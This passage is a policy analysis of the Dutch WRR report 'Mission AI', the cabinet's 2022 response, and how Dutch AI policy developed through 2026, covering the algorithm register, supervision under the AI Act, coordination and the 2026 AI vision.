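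The Dutch cabinet listed existing schemes. The Dutch AI Coalition ran online courses for care workers, teachers and people in the creative industries, and education had its own consultation bodies. The Social and Economic Council, which advises the government on economic policy, had a working group on digitalisation with members from unions and employers' organisations. That working group comes closest to what Mission AI recommended. The courses for care workers don't help a patients' association argue with a hospital, and the cabinet didn't mention works councils or subsidies for such associations.

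The council also noticed that people pay more attention to the data that go into an AI system than to the quality of its results. Feedback on results can be hard to get. An employer who uses an algorithm to select applicants never learns how the rejected ones would have performed, and it takes years to find out whether software gave a pupil the right advice about schools. A supplier's commercial interests can also hinder feedback. Prins and colleagues called the benefits scandal a tragic example of poor feedback. They wanted a compulsory feedback standard in the public sector, so that developers would hear from both the officials who use a system and the citizens it affects.

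The cabinet endorsed the aim. It wrote that the draft AI Act required feedback between developers, users and citizens before high-risk systems could be certified, but neither of the cabinet's two examples involved citizens. Developers would have to explain a system to its users, and users would have to report risks to the developers. For the government's own algorithms, the cabinet cited a guideline that calls for regular evaluation.

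The cabinet cited the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, as evidence that agencies already involved citizens. The bank consults citizen panels of about 250 people while it develops, uses and evaluates algorithms. Other agencies could usefully copy this, but a panel can't replace a way for parents wrongly suspected of fraud to reach the people responsible for the model. The cabinet did not commit itself to the compulsory standard.

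### Regulation

For this task, the council asked what legal frameworks society needs. Lawmakers had mostly reacted to separate problems, such as bias in fraud detection, and had given less thought to the wider effects. Governments once had to decide whether electricity cables should run above or below ground, and to weigh roads for cars against nature. AI raises similar questions about what the council called the "digital living environment". If government waited too long to address them, a few companies might gain so much power that it would be almost impossible to reverse.

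The council recommended a broad legislative agenda, modelled partly on a 1998 government memorandum about the "electronic highway", as people then called the internet. That memorandum gave lawmakers a test for new legislation and an action plan with priorities. The new agenda should set out the goals, general approach, instruments and implementation. It should also list existing provisions whose meaning for AI needed clarifying soon, such as those on liability and automated decisions.

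The Dutch cabinet agreed that the state must actively steer how AI enters society. But it thought the right instrument depends on the context, and saw no use in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate. It considered the constitution, human rights treaties and European privacy law a solid foundation, which new EU legislation would extend.

The cabinet's position on instruments was reasonable, since the council itself insisted that nobody can foresee the effects of a system technology. But the proposed agenda covered more than instruments. A government can decide what it most wants to protect, and which open questions to settle first, before choosing between a statute and a code of conduct. The council was not in the best position to argue this, because it had itself refused to list the values at stake.

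The council also wanted legislation on three developments that shape how AI enters society: surveillance, government's dependence on private companies, and the power of the largest technology firms. The police, for instance, must follow strict rules, but citizens might start using private facial recognition apps to look for suspects themselves. Government would then lose control of an area it is responsible for.

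The cabinet fully accepted that curbing surveillance by companies takes more than rules on particular kinds of data collection, because much of the internet economy makes money from data. It said the EU could change this most effectively and described the forthcoming laws. The Digital Markets Act would stop the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. The Data Act would make it easier to switch between cloud providers.

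This makes some sense, because the Netherlands could do little about Google on its own. But the council had also named steps the country could take itself, including changes to Dutch competition law, purchasing that does not simply favour the big suppliers, and public digital services for health care and education. The cabinet did not address these in its answer. It also treated surveillance mainly as something companies do, although the state had built SyRI.

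### Positioning

The last task concerns the Netherlands' relations with the rest of the world. The council expected that if the country neglected this task, it would miss economic opportunities and be unprepared for new security risks.

Prins and colleagues disliked the popular image of AI as a race and thought the Netherlands would gain more from cooperation. Their example was CERN, where European countries pooled their research and became leaders in particle physics. They paid special attention to technical standards, since China was trying to turn its own into international norms. A small country also has little protection in conflicts between great powers, and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML was already caught in the trade conflict between the United States and China. The council therefore recommended an "AI diplomacy" that would coordinate Dutch efforts on research, standards, legislation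 and the protection of companies.

The Dutch cabinet accepted this and named the EU as its main arena. It promised a more strategic approach to standards and announced an international conference on military AI for 2023. Much of the rest of its list was trade missions, including one to Silicon Valley with Queen Máxima the month before. These are closer to export promotion than to the strategy the council had in mind. The cabinet admitted that it was still working out how to improve coordination.

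On security, the council worried about an "information war", in which states and other groups manipulate people with techniques such as deepfakes, and about "digital dictatorship", in which authoritarian governments use technology to watch and control their populations. China and Russia export the tools for this, and Western companies contribute. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a Dutch firm, Noldus, had supplied software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The council wanted limits on both imports and exports of such technology, and a common European position on digital sovereignty. As a quick first step, it asked for the annual Dutch cybersecurity assessment to cover the information war.

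The cabinet pointed to existing export controls, under which the government can require a licence to export surveillance software if there are clear signs that it contributes to human rights violations. A new law also let the government screen foreign investments for risks to national security. The cabinet rightly added that full digital autonomy was neither feasible nor desirable, because supply chains span the world, though the council had not asked for it.

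The cabinet would not promise to change the cybersecurity assessment. That document deals with cyber incidents and covers disinformation only when it is clearly linked to them. The intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator discuss disinformation, where relevant, in a separate assessment of threats from other states. Experts draw up both documents without political steering, so the cabinet was reluctant to commit to any particular content. This is probably the best argument in its reply, because the power to order a chapter on disinformation would also let ministers have one removed.

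### The coordination centre

The cabinet had asked about additional instruments, and the council answered that government needed a "policy infrastructure", meaning organisations that could keep working on the five tasks. For cars, the Dutch state ended up with separate bodies to manage main roads, register vehicles and hold driving tests. The council expected something similar for AI and wanted to start with an AI coordination centre.

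The centre would connect ministries, regulators and executive agencies, many of which were separately struggling with the same questions. It could publish a yearly report monitoring AI in the Netherlands for parliament to debate, and help prepare the legislative agenda and an AI licence for civil servants. The council wanted the centre to be independent but housed within one or more ministries, possibly with an advisory board of outside experts.

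At first the centre would have no power to make policy, so the council also wanted a ministerial subcouncil, a standing committee of ministers that prepares cabinet decisions in one field. Ministers could then act quickly on the centre's findings. The subcouncil would cover digitalisation as a whole, including AI and cybersecurity.

The council thought it was too early to call for a ministry or regulator devoted to AI. Either would take a lot of time and money to set up and might duplicate existing bodies. It was also still unclear which questions needed a central approach. An authority that had to decide which algorithms are acceptable would need to know the rules and practices of fields as different as health care and defence. The draft AI Act would require the Netherlands to designate a national supervisory authority anyway.

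Instead of the centre, the Dutch cabinet offered the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering (ACD), a committee of senior officials from nearly all ministries, which had started work that summer. The ACD dealt with digitalisation in general. To support it on AI, the ministries would hold regular talks, gather information from agencies and regulators, and keep track of relevant research and policy. This covers much of the connecting work the council had in mind but leaves out the yearly monitor and the subcouncil, even though the council had called political backing essential.

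An internal note of 30 September 2022, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (2022), makes the reasons clearer. Officials wrote that, when it took office, the cabinet had chosen not to create a new subcouncil. They had also drafted passages about an "AI unit" to follow up the council's advice, but the ministries could not agree on its design and staffing. They changed those passages after a discussion in the ACD on 31 August. Adriaansens (2022) sent the note to parliament on 18 October, explaining that the ministry had mistakenly not prepared the decision document that should have accompanied the reply.

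The council had complained that responsibility for AI was scattered across government, and the dispute over the unit somewhat supports that complaint. The dispute also shows a weakness in the council's plan, because a centre without powers of its own would have depended on the same ministries to cooperate.

On supervision, by contrast, the cabinet went further than the council had advised. In its letter, it announced a supervisor for algorithms, to be set up during 2023.

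## What Dutch policy did with the report (2023–2026)

In January 2023, three months after the cabinet's reply, Springer published the English edition of *Mission AI*, which is free to download. The council argued on the WRR page announcing the book, *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology*, that such general advice is also useful to other governments. The report's influence is easier to trace in the Netherlands, where the council's terms were adopted more widely than its recommendations.

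### Reception and the spread of a term

The first reactions were friendly. Kees van der Klauw, who managed the Dutch AI Coalition, said the coalition "fully supports the conclusions and recommendations" and that they matched goals it had held since it began. The Amsterdam organisation Waag included the report in a collection of learning materials. Waag's *WRR Rapport 105 — Opgave AI* called the report the "flagship Dutch policy framing" of AI and recommended the five tasks to libraries and community organisations unsure what to do about the technology. Neither organisation was fully independent of the report, since the council had consulted people from the coalition and two of Waag's staff had commented on the draft. The opposition MP who complained in parliament of an evasive manoeuvre was criticising the cabinet's reply, not the council's advice.

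The term "system technology" spread mostly through the Social and Economic Council (SER). The cabinet cited *Mission AI* in the first footnote of its request for the SER's advice on AI and work. In its project plan, the SER quoted a draft of that request, including the claim that AI could have a large impact everywhere "as a system technology". It also wrote in the plan that embedding succeeds when social and technological aspects reinforce each other, which is close to the WRR's account.

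The SER's advice, *AI en werk* (2025), has a section on "AI as a new system technology", almost exactly the WRR's subtitle. The SER also made the idea more practical by describing how AI can affect work. AI can let people do dangerous jobs remotely, but software that gives warehouse workers each instruction and rates every task can increase their stress and reduce their autonomy. The SER concluded that such effects depend largely on the choices people make when developing and introducing a system. It recommended investment in AI, dignified work, continued learning and preparation for effects on income distribution.

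By December 2025 the term "system technology" was no longer always credited to the council. In *Arbeid en AI*, a set of slides on the website of the trade union FNV, Van der Meulen (2025) compared AI with steam and electricity and credited the SER with the insight that AI is a system technology.

Ministers could accept the idea without changing much. In May 2025 Dirk Beljaarts, then minister of Economic Affairs, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the SER had advised more of the same effort and no drastic change of course. The cabinet formally replied on 6 November 2026, almost eighteen months after the advice. It began by stating that AI will certainly bring change and that the question is how to steer it.

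Direct references to the WRR report are harder to find in recent policy. In 2025, ministers answering questions from the Tweede Kamer about the labour market listed it in a footnote, alongside studies by the SER, the Rathenau Institute and the OECD. A similar footnote in a later cabinet letter on AI to the Tweede Kamer lists four reports, all from 2025. They include Peter Wennink's report on future prosperity, the state investor Invest-NL's study of AI investment, and the AI Deltaplan, a strategy from a private initiative. Newer reports normally replace a four-year-old one, but judging by their titles, these seem more concerned with investment and growth than with how a society absorbs a technology.

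### The algorithm register

The algorithm register has made the most visible progress of the council's proposals. According to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), the government launched it in December 2022 with 109 algorithms. The interior ministry later dated the launch to early 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the cabinet's promise in October 2022 to set one up.

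The Algorithm Register grew slowly at first, to 291 entries by February 2024. Its *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda and Roermond had not joined. These numbers don't show how complete the register is, because nobody has a full count of the algorithms in use. In 2024 Gemeente.nu wrote that the published entries covered only a fraction of the risky algorithms.

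The law still does not require algorithms to be registered, according to the government's published position. The cabinet promised in 2022 to require it eventually, but the lower house wanted to move faster. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that a large majority backed a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66. The motion demanded that central government register every new high-risk algorithm and assess its effect on human rights.

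State secretary Van Marum rejected a general legal duty in September 2025. In his letter for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), he called it not yet opportune. He put his trust in other measures:

- Ministries had promised to register the high-risk AI systems they used by the end of 2025.
- The government would turn its Algorithm Framework, a guide to responsible use, into standards that an independent auditor can check.
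- The central government's audit service would test whether entries in the register were accurate and complete.

The last of these comes close to the periodic evaluation the council had wanted, but it is a single investigation rather than a standing duty. A promise from ministries also does not cover many of the bodies that deal most directly with citizens. Municipalities, for example, decide on social assistance, and some have published nothing.

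Even within central government there are exceptions. The justice ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it and the asylum ministry had identified 32 algorithms and AI systems they had to publish. Their agencies could withhold information and keep an internal record when publication would damage an important interest, such as a criminal investigation. This is sensible for some police tools, but it weakens the register where people are least able to find out that software has singled them out. A court ruled against SyRI largely because nobody could check it. The finance ministry scheduled the tax administration's entries for 2025 and the benefits office's for 2026, so the office at the centre of the childcare scandal was among the last.

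Van Marum traced the register partly to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver, and his letter does not mention the WRR. The house adopted that motion after the inquiry into the benefits scandal, ten months before *Mission AI* appeared. The Netherlands would almost certainly have had a register without the WRR. The WRR's more distinctive contribution was its advice that publishing entries is not enough, which the government has been slower to act on.

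### Supervision under the AI Act

Dutch supervision also has other origins. Since 2023, a directorate of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, has coordinated supervision of algorithms that threaten fundamental rights. The cabinet announced this supervisor in 2022.

The EU's AI Act then required every member state to designate supervisors, and the cabinet divided supervision among ten existing authorities. A chart in Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026) gives the AP responsibility for prohibited uses and most high-risk ones, including AI in education, recruitment, benefits, policing and migration. Two financial regulators, the AFM and the central bank DNB, cover financial firms' use of AI for credit scoring and insurance premiums, and the labour inspectorate covers AI in lifts. The Rijksinspectie Digitale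 Infrastructuur (RDI), which supervises digital infrastructure, becomes the central contact point. Under the cabinet's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

This division fits the council's argument that one authority could hardly know the rules and practices of every field. It also brings back the problem the council wanted a coordination centre to solve. MPs from D66, by then a governing party, pointed out that the plan relies heavily on ten supervisors sharing what they learn. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026) supported much of the draft law but objected that the split between the AFM and DNB would obstruct effective supervision.

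That law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, was still a draft when the AFM commented in June 2026. The European Commission's "omnibus" package, which the government described to the Tweede Kamer, proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The cabinet had relied on those rules in 2022 when it responded to the council's proposals for an AI licence and a feedback standard, so each postponement leaves a gap in Dutch policy that a national measure could have filled.

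### Coordination within government

The council had wanted its AI coordination centre to combine several tasks. *Opgave ai. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, a slide presentation for parliament, describes a centre that would monitor AI, support ministries, bring new developments to politicians' attention, help MPs prepare for debates and act as the official contact point under the draft AI Act.

In 2026 several bodies share this work. The RDI will be the contact point, and according to the law publisher Conventus Law, it will coordinate supervision jointly with the AP. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, presents the cabinet's AI policy. Her title makes responsibility clearer than it was in 2021, when the council found it scattered across ministries. But she shares international AI policy with two ministers, and a state secretary has less power to settle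 disputes than the standing committee of ministers the council recommended.

The nearest thing to a new central body is a possible AI safety institute. Prime minister Rob Jetten said in September 2026 that he wanted one (*Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, Nieuws.nl, 2026). The cabinet is exploring an institute modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute and expects advice on it in December, according to *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The institute would look out for new risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation. This overlaps with the council's idea of a body that warns politicians early, but a safety institute would probably do little to help a municipality buy software or a ministry write a law.

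### Training and legislation

The AI licence the council proposed has not been introduced, and the evidence on training is not encouraging. The CTIVD oversees the two Dutch intelligence services. Its report *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) found that both were developing and using AI and automated data analysis faster than they were introducing the accompanying rules, safeguards and AI literacy. The services handle exceptionally sensitive data and have a dedicated overseer, so ordinary agencies are probably not much further ahead.

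The council's call for a broad legislative agenda also had little effect. Conventus Law notes that the Netherlands did not use the AI Act's limited room for additional national requirements. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked about AI agents, which can operate other software on their own, the government's answer relied on the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Van Marum did mention separate work on algorithmic decision-making and automated selection, two subjects on which the council wanted clearer law. Such projects deal with one problem at a time, an approach the council had criticised.

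Politicians have given more attention to dependence on large technology companies, another subject on which the council wanted legislation. The Rathenau Instituut attributes this to geopolitics, particularly Donald Trump's second administration, and notes that the 2026 coalition agreement draws on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The council had warned of this dependence in 2021, but its warning was evidently not the reason for the increased attention.

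The same goes for AI diplomacy. In July 2026, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) sent parliament an international AI strategy, as the council had asked for. They presented it as fulfilling a May 2024 motion by the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra and a promise to a senator. The motion had already led the intelligence services and the counterterrorism coordinator to publish an analysis of how AI strengthens threats to the country. In 2022 the cabinet had declined to promise the council a chapter on information war in the cybersecurity assessment, but parliament obtained something similar through the motion. In its letter presenting the strategy to the senate, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2026) cites recent advanced models and the papal encyclical on AI as signs of the subject's growing importance.

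### Generative AI and the 2026 vision

ChatGPT appeared a year after *Mission AI*, and the government responded with a separate vision on generative AI in January 2024. The cabinet wrote that the technology must serve human wellbeing, prosperity, sustainability, justice and safety, and always comply with public values. It tied the document to its agenda for "value-driven digitalisation". These aims are unobjectionable but too general to help a civil servant decide whether to use a chatbot for a letter about someone's benefits. More specific direction was still unfinished in November 2026, when NL Digital Government, the government's information site, listed a vision on the use of generative models within government as work in progress, due at the end of the year.

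The current cabinet, a coalition of D66 and the centre-right parties VVD and CDA, set out its wider AI policy in a letter on 6 November 2026. The cabinet (2026) opened the letter by writing, much as the council might have, that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, the labour market, government and national security, and that this change was well under way.

The council's 2021 report asked the government to choose sectors for an "AI identity". The cabinet refused in 2022 to favour particular sectors. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) reports that its successor chose five: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. It picked them because economic opportunities and public needs coincide there, which was also the council's reasoning. The new cabinet also wants public bodies to buy AI jointly more often and to share systems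 that work. Neither IO+ nor Gore-Langton mentions the WRR in connection with these choices, so it is uncertain whether the report influenced them. The government also had its own reasons to pick sectors, because it was worried about American and Chinese technology.

Other parts of the vision resemble the engagement task. Citizens will be able to discuss the opportunities and limits of AI on a government website in 2027 and 2028. This is welcome, but it comes after the cabinet has chosen its sectors. An open consultation is also no substitute for the support the council wanted for patients' groups and tenants' associations.

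The vision's obvious weakness is funding. The only amount it gives is 120 million euros for taking part in a European AI project, and the cabinet had already set that money aside in September. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the plan "a toothless tiger", Gore-Langton reports. Plans for computing power and data centres, including an "AI factory" in Groningen, will follow in early 2027. The council had stressed that a technology works well only in suitable surroundings, so the delay affects the most practical part of its advice.

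Demystification also remains unfinished. An essay in a magazine for public officials, Binnenlands Bestuur's *Vertrouw niet blind op de ‘grote kansen’ van AI* (2026), complains that statements about AI often promise "great opportunities" and then demand large investments, while few people ask how real the opportunities are or how to realise them. The criticism is fair for some government language, though by late 2026 underestimating the technology has become at least as harmful.

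MPs have begun to ask about AI becoming smarter than people, a possibility the council listed among its myths. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if that happened, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026) began her answer by observing that AI is getting better step by step at more and more tasks. That is a better starting point than the council's 2021 view that human-level AI would require breakthroughs nobody could foresee.

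The council itself seems to have turned to narrower questions. An automated news summary, PulseAugur's *Dutch Council for Government Policy researches reskilling for AI-driven job market changes*, reports that the council has started a study of how retraining can keep up with changes in the labour market. In its announcement, the council cites technological innovation in general as the reason, so the study may extend *Mission AI*'s recommendations on training but is unlikely to revisit the report's judgement of how capable AI would become.
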